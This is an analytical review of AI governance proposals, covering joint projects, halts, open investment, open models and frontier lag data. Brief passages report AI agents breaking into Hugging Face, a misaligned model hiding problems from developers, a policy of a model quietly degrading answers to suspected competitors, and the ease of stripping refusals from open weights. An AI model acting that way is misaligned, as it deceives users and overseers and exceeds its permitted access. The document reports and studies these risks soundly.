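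Members would need the project's permission for any training run of their own above 10<sup>27</sup> calculations. They would also have to let inspectors check that the resulting model couldn't automate much AI research. Non-members that accepted the same limit would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, part of its profits, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. China could join, but not as a founder, because MacAskill assumes the United States wouldn't accept it as one. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

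MacAskill thinks the United States might agree to a joint project in order to share the cost, recruit foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies would also have some leverage, since the Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that chip factories need. He admits such threats look unlikely today, but expects countries to behave very differently if they come to believe that an intelligence explosion is close.

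MacAskill's main hesitations are that the arrangement would be so unusual, that a group of governments might decide slowly or badly, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. It would also speed AI up at first, because the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, to get decisively ahead. He would gladly accept earlier AGI in return for the ability to stop and start development. The plan fails if the project gets its lead and its members then can't agree to stop.

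### A partnership that absorbs its rivals

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explores a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and leading AI and chip companies. It resembles the F-35 fighter programme, which an American contractor led and allies helped to fund. The allies in Belfield's partnership would have less say than in Intelsat for AGI. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and to notify or consult its partners, who could object or leave but not outvote it. The main data centres would be in the United States.

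The partnership would begin with a pilot project. It would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, train one frontier model with them, and use the work to demonstrate careful testing and strong security. If the pilot succeeded, the partners would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger model. Private developers could continue their own work, but chipmakers would sell their best chips first, and eventually perhaps only, to the partnership, which would pass them on when it upgraded. Companies outside the partnership could train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. Belfield hopes this would bring most frontier training into one project without banning it elsewhere.

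Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a harmful race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. It ranks below a national project on security, and he considers the allied project the least feasible of the three. These are his own judgements, and he notes that the field has no consensus. He thinks an allied project would help keep the peace partly because an American president would struggle to hide a training run from so many partners, so rivals would have less reason to fear a surprise attack. The partnership could also show rivals edited versions of its risk assessments.

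Unlike MacAskill, Belfield rules out Chinese membership because of the risk of espionage. He acknowledges that the partnership would cut perhaps four frontier projects to one, add bureaucracy and lose some of the variety that competition produces. The F-35 programme itself is notorious for delays and overspending. Belfield's financial argument has weakened since 2024. He expected training costs to exceed what almost any company could pay and so push governments to pool their money, but investors have since given OpenAI $110 billion in a single funding round.

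In the comments, a Forethought author described a narrower design that would centralise only pre-training, the first stage of building a model. A single body would pre-train models, test them for catastrophic risks and do any further training those tasks required. It couldn't sell anything. More than five companies would adapt its models to particular uses and compete for customers. Western developers would no longer race to pre-train larger models, and the central body couldn't charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying.

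Belfield considers a similar arrangement for his partnership, in which licensed companies would receive its models much as power stations receive fuel from a central uranium enrichment plant. Inspectors would make sure nobody copied the weights or trained the models to have dangerous abilities.

The central body would still have the most powerful models, including some that could do research to help improve them. The Forethought author says someone needs to work out whether the body's power could be limited. The companies might also keep racing, because much of a model's ability now comes from the later stages of training, and this design leaves much of that work to them.

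### The case for stopping

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit founded in 2000, worked mostly on technical safety research before turning to policy. Its Technical Governance Team argues for a halt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The team thinks the field is on track to build superintelligence with little or no understanding of how it works and no reliable way to control it, and that human extinction is the likely result. If that is right, it doesn't much matter whether a cautious company or an alliance of democracies builds it first, because neither would know how to make it safe.

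The team wants governments to start by building what it calls an Off Switch, meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to monitor AI development and stop it on demand. Even governments that doubted AI would escape control could want one, since it would also help against terrorists. The halt would be a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI. It would last until researchers had good reason to think they could continue without risking catastrophe, which might take decades.

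The team rated four possible futures by their risks. Lock-in here means a harmful situation that becomes permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off Switch and halt** | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US national project** | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light regulation, much as today** | High | High | Medium | Medium |
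| **Rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage** | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are also judgements. According to the team, the drawbacks of a halt include that it would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and isn't a complete strategy. The table has no row for an allied project or for Plan A, which came out 14 months later.

Open research looks much worse to people who want a halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's team says developers should protect their algorithms as well as their weights. Someone who steals them can join the race, and each new frontier developer makes a worldwide halt harder to coordinate. A rule requiring everyone to publish would give the same help to anyone who wanted it.

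A commenter in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, who admires MIRI but doesn't speak for it, goes further and argues that stopping discoveries from spreading would slow the whole field. The commenter says AI has advanced mainly because researchers gave their discoveries away. Google, for example, published the transformer, the architecture on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their success. Ideally, the commenter would also close the AI companies and ban investment in new ones.

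This commenter sees little value in regulating research while it continues. Plan A relies on outsiders to spot dangerous work and press companies to change course. The commenter puts the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of control at 98% if the large companies keep advancing roughly as they do now. At those odds, catching some of their mistakes would hardly help, and almost any delay would be worth having. A reader who thinks the risk is 20%, and that public scrutiny could halve it, has good reason to prefer openness, even if they agree with the commenter about how publication affects the race.

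### Whether a halt would last

The AI Futures Project included a halt in its scenario as Plan S, and one co-author wrote that it might even be better than Plan A. The main objection to a halt is that the deal could break down before anyone had solved alignment. A government that signs can lose power, and its successor may oppose the agreement, as happened with the Iran nuclear deal. If the deal collapsed, the race would resume from roughly where it had stopped.

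Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the scenario's authors see about a 48% chance of Plan A's agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. That large a risk is a problem for Plan A too. Their case for the plan depends on what people could do before the deal failed. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo said that human researchers alone probably wouldn't solve alignment even in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers of human ability, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years. Developers could build such systems under Plan A but not under a halt.

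The plan then depends on those AI researchers being trustworthy, which supporters of a halt doubt. Kokotajlo shares some of the worry. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, asked why companies couldn't learn from their mistakes, as OpenAI could after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. He answered that a clever misaligned system might hide the problem until it was too late to fix. If alignment remained unsolved, Plan A would let the pause at expert level continue indefinitely. The two camps therefore disagree more about how capable AI should be when governments stop it than about whether to stop.

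Supporters of a halt also have to explain what people would do with the time. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion suggested using it to raise human intelligence, perhaps through genetics, and leaving the decision about superintelligence to wiser people. Kokotajlo replied that a large rise in intelligence across the whole population would take at least 40 years, even if everything moved extremely quickly. He also wasn't convinced that cleverer people would be more careful, since many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are very clever.

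Another participant proposed making a halt much harder to reverse. Governments would destroy many of the existing AI chips, the factories that make advanced chips and the machines they depend on, and would disperse the engineers. If the deal then collapsed, countries would need an estimated 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again, and could negotiate a new deal in the meantime. The participant also thought governments could control factories better than ideas, because companies would describe new methods vaguely and others would copy them before regulators could agree on whether to object. The participant guessed that Plan A's rules couldn't slow algorithmic progress by more than half.

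One of the AI Futures Project authors thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about covert projects. Under Plan A, a country with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little, because the open projects would have far more. If everyone else had dismantled their chips, the same hidden project could make its algorithms 10 or even 100 times as efficient by 2040 and be a few years from automating AI research. The participant answered that spies would probably find such a project and that other countries would then bomb it. Most of its chips would also wear out after about five years, and there would be no factory left to replace them.

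## The case for many developers under ordinary competition

Plan A, a joint project and a halt would each give governments far more control over AI than they have now. Some people who also worry about a single winner would rather let companies keep competing. They want outsiders to get a share of advanced AI by investing in the leading companies, building a rival, or using models and research that others give away. None of this would require developers to slow down together or publish their training methods.

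### Buying into the leading companies

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies develop AGI and that people and governments worldwide be able to buy shares in them. The host government, most likely the United States, would set safety rules and could block a dangerous model. It would also promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, thinks the present arrangement is already roughly like this, and he offers the model partly as a reason to keep it.

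Bostrom's main argument is that property law is old and well tested, while any treaty organisation for AGI would be new. Governments have broken promises about shared technology before. In 1946 the US Congress cut Britain off from nuclear technology that the two countries had developed together. Wide ownership would also give powerful people a personal reason to defend the companies' independence. A Chinese investor with a large stake in an American developer would profit from its success, and might be a little less keen to race against or sabotage it. Bostrom doesn't expect this to make rival states give up their own projects.

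Bostrom's model has two versions, and he doesn't choose between them. In the first, the government would help one chosen developer gain a big lead. It could subsidise that developer, restrict competitors' access to chips and waive antitrust law so that the developer could buy its competitors. In the second, several companies would compete and the government would favour none of them. Competition should bring lower prices and faster progress if AGI is much like other technologies, but a single leader could pause more easily if the main danger is misaligned superintelligence.

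Only the several-company version is ordinary competition. The one-company version is more like Intelsat for AGI, except that private investors could own it and vote. Bostrom points out that investors who didn't know which of several companies would win could buy shares in all of them. That would protect their savings if one company became a monopoly, but it wouldn't stop the monopoly.

### Profit without much control

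A foreign government can already regulate AI products at home and put diplomatic pressure on Washington. Owning shares in the developer would also give it a claim on profits and some votes. If the developer were a public benefit corporation, it would have a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit, and Bostrom thinks foreign governments could sue it in American courts for neglecting that purpose.

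In his paper, foreign countries' strongest powers don't come from shares. A country could seize data centres on its own territory if the United States broke its promises. Data centres could also need regular coded messages from a minimum number of countries to keep running, so that several countries could shut them down by withholding their messages together.

Owning shares would not guarantee access to the technology either. Bostrom thinks the host government might restrict foreign sales of the best AI. American officials can already block foreigners from buying a controlling stake in a sensitive company, and sometimes a large minority stake. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its best public model in June 2026, foreign shareholders could not have voted to restore it.

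Investors' control also depends on the type of share they can buy. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, others ten and others a thousand. The ten-vote shares could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and the thousand-vote shares could go to founders and other key parties. Someone with a million thousand-vote shares would have as many votes as someone with a billion one-vote shares. Bostrom would like votes and profits to be widely spread, but his model doesn't require it.

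This became a practical matter when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that several of the company's suppliers bought shares alongside the public. Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The voting rights below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

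| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Public investors; the founders also own some | One vote per share, 49.9% of general votes in total |
| **F** | A company run by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes |
| **T** | An independent trust | Elects and removes most of the board |
| **E** | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |
| **N** | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

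Suppose investors from one country bought 20% of the Class A shares, matching the 20% of a company that Bostrom mentions as a possible upper limit for a single country. The investors would have about 10% of the general votes and no say in filling most board seats. Even someone who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general votes. The founders' special share and the trust's share carry no right to profits, so the people with the most control don't need to own most of the company.

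The trust exists to stop the pursuit of profit from overriding Anthropic's public purpose, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. According to NDTV Profit, they can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but they can replace most of the directors. A foreign investor who wanted Anthropic to be more careful might welcome this arrangement, but would still be relying on the trustees' judgement. Profits may also take a while, since The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will burn through billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market.

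Bostrom argues that open investment would still be fairer than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide ownership of shares.

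Bostrom's comparison assumes that votes are proportional to shares. If seven people hold 50.1% of the votes and everyone else's votes are as unequal as world share ownership, the coefficient rises to between 0.95 and 0.96. By this measure, an Anthropic-style company would spread control about as unequally as the national project, although it would spread profits more widely. The comparison probably understates how unequal control of the national project would be, since ordinary Americans would be unlikely to have equal influence over it. Bostrom also notes that governments around the world would tax shareholders' gains and could spend the money on people who own no shares.

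### A frontier developer for the middle powers

A country that wants control as well as profit could help build its own frontier developer. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership among "bridge powers", countries that have strong researchers and some computing power but can't keep up with the frontier alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the plan, and its authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

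They think these countries face a bad choice. If the countries rely on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy their data, hold back its best models or cut them off. If they avoid foreign AI, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. A shared developer would guarantee them access to a model that no foreign government could withdraw.

Pooling makes sense because training costs the same whether one country or twenty use the model, and each country could pay for its own use. The partnership would therefore concentrate research and training at a few sites, while companies in the member countries adapted the models and sold products based on them.

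The members would start far behind the United States, which in October 2025 had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to the paper's data. The other members of the G7 group of rich democracies had 79,000 combined, about a fourteenth as much. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip counted as one H100, the five would together have about half of what the United States had in 2025. Newer chips are faster, but American companies are buying those too.

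Money is a bigger problem. The authors project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $500 million in 2025, and that the hardware for the leading data centre will cost $20.6 billion. They extend past growth rates and warn that this method is unreliable. Other forecasts they cite are far higher, including one of hundreds of billions of dollars for a single computing cluster by 2028.

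EU commitments of just over €20 billion would therefore buy roughly one leading cluster in 2028, with little left for failed experiments or the next generation. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep paying for both. Abecassis and colleagues accept that investment must rise significantly, but hope the partnership can spend less than its rivals by betting on new methods. They cite DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, whose models came fairly close to the frontier for less money, though neither example shows that a developer can reach the frontier and stay there while spending less.

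The paper makes a more confident claim about talent. It reports that 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The list comes from Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, and covers researchers tagged "machine learning". Someone counts towards the 87 if they either work outside the two countries or originally came from outside them, so a Canadian who has worked in California for 20 years would count.

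The figure is a generous estimate of how many of these researchers the partnership might attract, since many would have to leave well-paid jobs and move. Citations also build up over years, so the list probably favours established academics over the engineers who manage today's largest training runs, many of whom can't publish their work. But a partnership wouldn't need all 87, and a smaller group might come for good salaries, enough chips and work they thought was in the public interest.

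Even with enough money and people, the partnership would depend on American chips. The paper acknowledges this and says that ending the dependence would take a separate investment in chipmaking. Until then, the US government could still cut off new chips, though it couldn't so easily withdraw a model already running in members' own data centres.

The partnership wouldn't necessarily make research more open. Members could share findings, but the authors expect much of the valuable knowledge to remain trade secrets. The founding countries would decide whether to license the models or release them to everyone.

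### Free models and a research commons

Open-weight models are a much cheaper way to gain independence. A hospital or ministry that downloads one can run it on its own computers and adapt it to the local language, and the developer can't switch it off. Small companies can build products without asking a large competitor for permission. Many developers can therefore take part even if only a few can afford to train the original models.

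The supply of such models depends on companies that could stop releasing them. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press companies to stop as models become more dangerous. Some free models come with restrictions, such as Meta's ban on most military uses of its Llama models. Someone still has to pay for each new generation. *All Watched Over* (2026) describes the trend as discouraging for people who want decentralised AI, because progress now depends on ever larger data centres and the United States is falling behind in open-weight AI.

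Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* calls for a research commons to fill this gap. Researchers from many institutions would share frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and willing companies would pay for it. Scientists could work at the frontier without joining one of a handful of secretive companies. Plan A would also give outsiders compute and access, but it would force developers to open their research, whereas Konwinski's commons would rely on companies choosing to contribute.

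As an example of what can happen when companies control access, Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy under which its model could quietly give worse answers to a user who seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic changed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make.

Konwinski also points to the internet, which grew quickly because its designers let anyone build on its basic protocols. But unlike a protocol, which costs almost nothing to copy, a frontier model costs billions of dollars to train and may be out of date within months. Konwinski admits that even a well-funded commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, but he hopes scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas that richer developers overlook. The commons might then produce good safety research and new designs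 without training a frontier model, though it would still depend on the companies it was meant to balance for access to the best models.

The main objection to open models is misuse. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, but someone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing, and the developer can't take the weights back. The AI Futures Project wants to publish research but not weights for this reason. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* explains that removing a finished model's refusals takes far less compute than training a new model from published code.

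Konwinski acknowledges the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons, but argues that more researchers should be able to study dangerous AI, because medicine and aviation became safer when many people could find mistakes and challenge assumptions. This is a good argument for letting researchers examine a model, but a weaker one for letting everyone download it, since one successful attacker could do more harm than many researchers could undo. A commons could let researchers study dangerous models on its own computers without releasing the weights, but Konwinski doesn't say what, if anything, it should withhold.

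It is also unclear whether weights or published research would be more useful for checking a model. The AI Futures Project thinks training code and data are easier to audit than weights, which nobody can read directly. A commenter on its reply to Krier would rather have the weights, because researchers have more techniques for examining a finished model. The commenter also thinks they would struggle to work out from the training data why a model cheats. One of the project's authors admitted that most of the training data would be in Plan A's closed database, where only AI systems could fully audit it.

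### Krier's criticism of Plan A

Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, he looks for a hopeful, decentralised way of living with AGI. His criticism of Plan A includes nine objections, and the AI Futures Project quotes that criticism at length in its reply.

Krier worries most about the state. Plan A treats concentrated power mainly as something AI companies might acquire, but he thinks governments have caused more of history's horrors than businesses have. The plan would have officials monitor data centres and decide which research to forbid, and would let them shut down most training compute. Krier thinks its inspections would catch countries that broke the agreement but wouldn't stop a government from abusing its new powers.

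The authors answer that the American government can already see inside data centres and can cripple an AI company with export controls or emergency powers. Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see what Washington sees. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 supports their point about existing powers. But a commenter replied that a president who uses such powers loses political support and may be defeated in court. Permanent monitoring could make intervention easier, even if officials gained no new legal authority. One of the authors accepted that greater government involvement is a drawback for anyone who expects governments to handle AI badly.

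Krier also thinks compulsory publication would weaken the incentive to discover better methods. To spread AI, he would encourage companies to build products and customers to adopt them. He compares limiting capabilities in order to spread AI to presenting rent control as a way to increase the housing supply.

Plan A accepts that publication would weaken the incentive and counts this as an advantage, since it already aims to slow algorithmic progress. Krier also cites Epoch AI research suggesting that algorithms have become less important relative to compute since about 2018. If so, publishing algorithms would do less to help followers catch up, but it would also weaken Krier's first argument, because the leaders would lose less than he fears.

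He thinks the economy grows far too fast in the scenario, and he doesn't expect American growth of 50% in 2032. In his view, an AI system that can do a task is a long way from a robot that is reliable, legal to use and part of a working business, and even further from robots that build more robots. The authors reply that they have argued for their forecasts in detail and that he doesn't engage with those arguments.

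He doubts that China would agree to the plan or let the public see what regulators were doing. The authors think China would come to accept a deal because its position gets worse as American AI improves. They concede one of his smaller points, that their proposed tax on AI systems used for persuasion needs more work.

The reply accuses Krier of misrepresenting the plan, but some readers thought it confused disagreement with misrepresentation. For instance, the authors insist that they don't propose nationalising AI companies, though a commenter thought a critic could still fairly call the plan nationalisation in practice. In the same discussion, one of the authors said that Plan A doesn't require total research transparency. Someone could therefore accept Krier's case against compulsory publication and still support a slowdown.

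### How powerful AI will be, and how much room there is for mistakes

One author thinks almost the whole dispute depends on whether AI will become much more capable than people. He imagines vast numbers of AI systems working at 100 or 1,000 times human speed, with far more knowledge than any person could acquire. If that happens, he can't see how the effects on the economy or the balance of power could be small. He suspects Krier doesn't expect AI to become that capable, but admits he doesn't understand Krier's views well.

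Krier says the disagreement is about whether superintelligence must arrive as a single entity with drives of its own, not about how capable AI will be. He thinks it could take other forms, and doesn't expect a sudden, uncontrollable leap. The authors reply that their scenario contains many AI systems with different goals, and that they also expect continuous progress. But they think AI could go from automating research to superintelligence in months or a few years.

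Another commenter argued that someone can believe in superintelligence and still expect slow change. Businesses may take years to reorganise, and customers may pay extra for things made by people. This would leave more time to adapt. Slow change in business is less reassuring about an AI system that escapes control or a small group that uses one to seize power, since neither has to wait for businesses to catch up.

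Both sides say they want to learn by trial and error. Krier argues that people understand AI far better now than they would if developers had stopped at GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Plan A accepts this point, and for that reason would let AI keep improving to about the most capable level that people can still control before pausing. It estimates that developers would have about ten years at that level to test their safety methods, compared with only a few months under ordinary competition.

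Trial and error works when people notice a mistake and can recover from it. A country that picks the wrong AI supplier can switch, and a company that releases a bad product can withdraw it. Krier himself makes an exception for a few dangers, such as biological threats, where he thinks governments should take precautions. The authors would add superintelligence to that list.

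## Whether leads grow, and whether published research would close them

The room for mistakes depends partly on how far ahead the leading developer is and how quickly others can catch up. One critic of Plan A estimated the American lead over China at about eight months and wasn't sure this would be enough for across-the-board dominance. An AI Futures Project author replied that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The two could agree on the number of months and still disagree about the danger, because the amount of progress developers make in a month can vary widely.

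### Lags and gaps

A follower's lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, while the gap is the difference between what the two can do today. If capability doubles every six months, a leader six months ahead is twice as capable as its follower. If it doubles every month, the same lag contains six doublings, and the leader is 64 times as capable.

The factor of 64 applies if the follower speeds up as much as the leader did, but six months later. Suppose the leader is twice as capable as the follower and both double their capability every six months, until the leader begins to double every month. The size of the lead a year after that change depends on when the follower also begins to double every month.

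| When the follower speeds up | Leader's capability compared with the follower's | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader | 2 times | 1 month |
| Six months later | 64 times | 6 months |
| Never | 2,048 times | 11 months |

A follower might speed up at the same time as the leader if the improvement came from a method that the leader published immediately and that anyone could afford to use. If the improvement needed more chips than the follower could get, the follower might never speed up. It would then be 11 months behind by the calendar, but at its old pace it would need five and a half years to reach the leader's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 distinguishes backward-looking gaps, like the 11 months here, from forward-looking ones, like the five and a half years. Most published lags are backward-looking,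 so they don't show how long the follower will take to catch up.

"Twice as capable" also needs a unit. Researchers often measure an AI system's capability by how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, did this for hacking with 291 tasks and ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the length of tasks that AI systems could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were about 5.7 months behind, or one doubling. The best closed models could handle tasks of about three hours, so the best open ones could handle tasks of about an hour and a half.

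The same study found that GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, could handle 10.5-hour tasks instead of 3.1-hour tasks when its limit was raised from two million tokens (pieces of text) to ten million. At the measured rate of doubling, that gain equals about ten months of progress. The lag between two models can therefore matter less than how much compute their users can devote to each task.

### How far behind the followers are

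*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the most recent comparison, uses an index that scores old and new models on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a public closed model had scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so the choice of date can easily change the answer by a month.

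Other researchers have focused on hacking, where the lag gives defenders time to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes how the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against several simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, an American government testing centre, assessed one of the same models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI has an index of hacking ability as well as a general one.

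| Measured by | Follower | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on this test | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
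| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | All Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

The results differ on where followers are weakest. CAISI's tests put GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking. It is also unclear whether the hacking lag is shrinking. AISI's 2026 result showed a shorter lag than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. But two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and AISI warned that its result couldn't predict whether open models would match them. The longer lag that Epoch AI measured in October may reflect those jumps or just different tests.

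Public tests probably understate how far open models lag, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that the open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about Moonshot's previous model, released in July 2026. He guessed that it was about six months behind in practice, although Raschka's index gives 95 days. He added that the lag was shorter than before, but that more progress now happens in each month.

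The lag of China's closed models is harder to estimate, because Epoch AI's seven-month average combines them with open ones and includes the long lags of earlier years. Raschka's index put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early December, so by that measure China as a whole was at most that far behind, and less if it had a better closed model. Since benchmarks can overstate a model's abilities somewhat, three to seven months is a reasonable current estimate for China's best models, open or closed.

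None of this shows a steadily growing lag. On the day their weights came out, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days in November 2026. The gap has tended to close and reopen. SemiAnalysis says the open model Mixtral was approaching GPT-4's level in late 2023 when OpenAI moved ahead again with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had roughly matched GPT-4o.

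### What public models leave out

All these figures compare models that the public can use, and the leaders have stronger ones that they haven't released. The lag between finished models is the public lag plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. Suppose a leader releases a model four months after finishing it. Three months later, a follower releases an equal model that it had finished one month before. The public lag is three months, but the follower finished its model six months after the leader did.

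Those extra months are valuable because the leader can use the unreleased model for research. If the leader waited longer before each release, its real lead could grow while the public lag stayed the same.

There is some evidence that public models understate how fast AI is advancing. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, but the acceleration became clear when METR included internal models. If progress has doubled in speed, a competitor that stays the same number of months behind is now further behind in capability.

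### Whether progress is speeding up

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, records how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. The measure is log-perplexity, or loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

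Most of the recent fall in loss happened quickly. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then began to fall again with GPT-5.3. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025, although the usual scaling laws would predict a slowdown.

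This doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 despite the similar loss, because OpenAI had greatly improved the later stages of training, in which models learn to reason. Part of the curve's shape may also come from the measurement, a concern the philosopher Toby Ord has raised. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic is a better guide to overall progress because it uses a broad index of capability.

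The cause of a leader's acceleration matters as much as its speed, because the cause affects how easily followers can copy it. OpenAI attributes its acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. A follower could copy a speed-up that came from human research once it learned the methods. To copy one that came from AI researchers, it would also need a strong enough model and the chips to run many copies of it.

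AI agents still succeed at some kinds of research task far more often than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that it is improving at real work more slowly than influential forecasts assumed. The agents' success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled in seven months, so his argument is stronger against the fastest forecasts than against acceleration in general.

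Followers kept up during the last clear acceleration in AI capabilities. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began to rise faster in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared, most clearly in programming and mathematics. Other developers learned to build such models within months. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap between open and closed models in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. An advance that rivals can copy easily may speed up all developers and narrow the gaps between them.

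Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, estimated in September 2026 that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At that rate, a leader 93 days ahead can handle tasks about one and a half times as long as the follower can, and a leader eight months ahead can handle tasks 2.7 times as long. These advantages are useful in business and perhaps in war, but they don't look like permanent dominance. If the doubling time fell to one month, a leader eight months ahead could handle tasks 256 times as long.

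Mozilla also estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones but doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That would be surprising given how much more compute the leaders have, and the estimate doesn't include their unreleased models.

### What followers could copy

Under Plan A, the United States would give up its lead in algorithms and keep its lead in compute. If, for example, a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower and methods that get three times as much out of each chip, it has a thirtyfold advantage. Publishing the methods would reduce that to tenfold.

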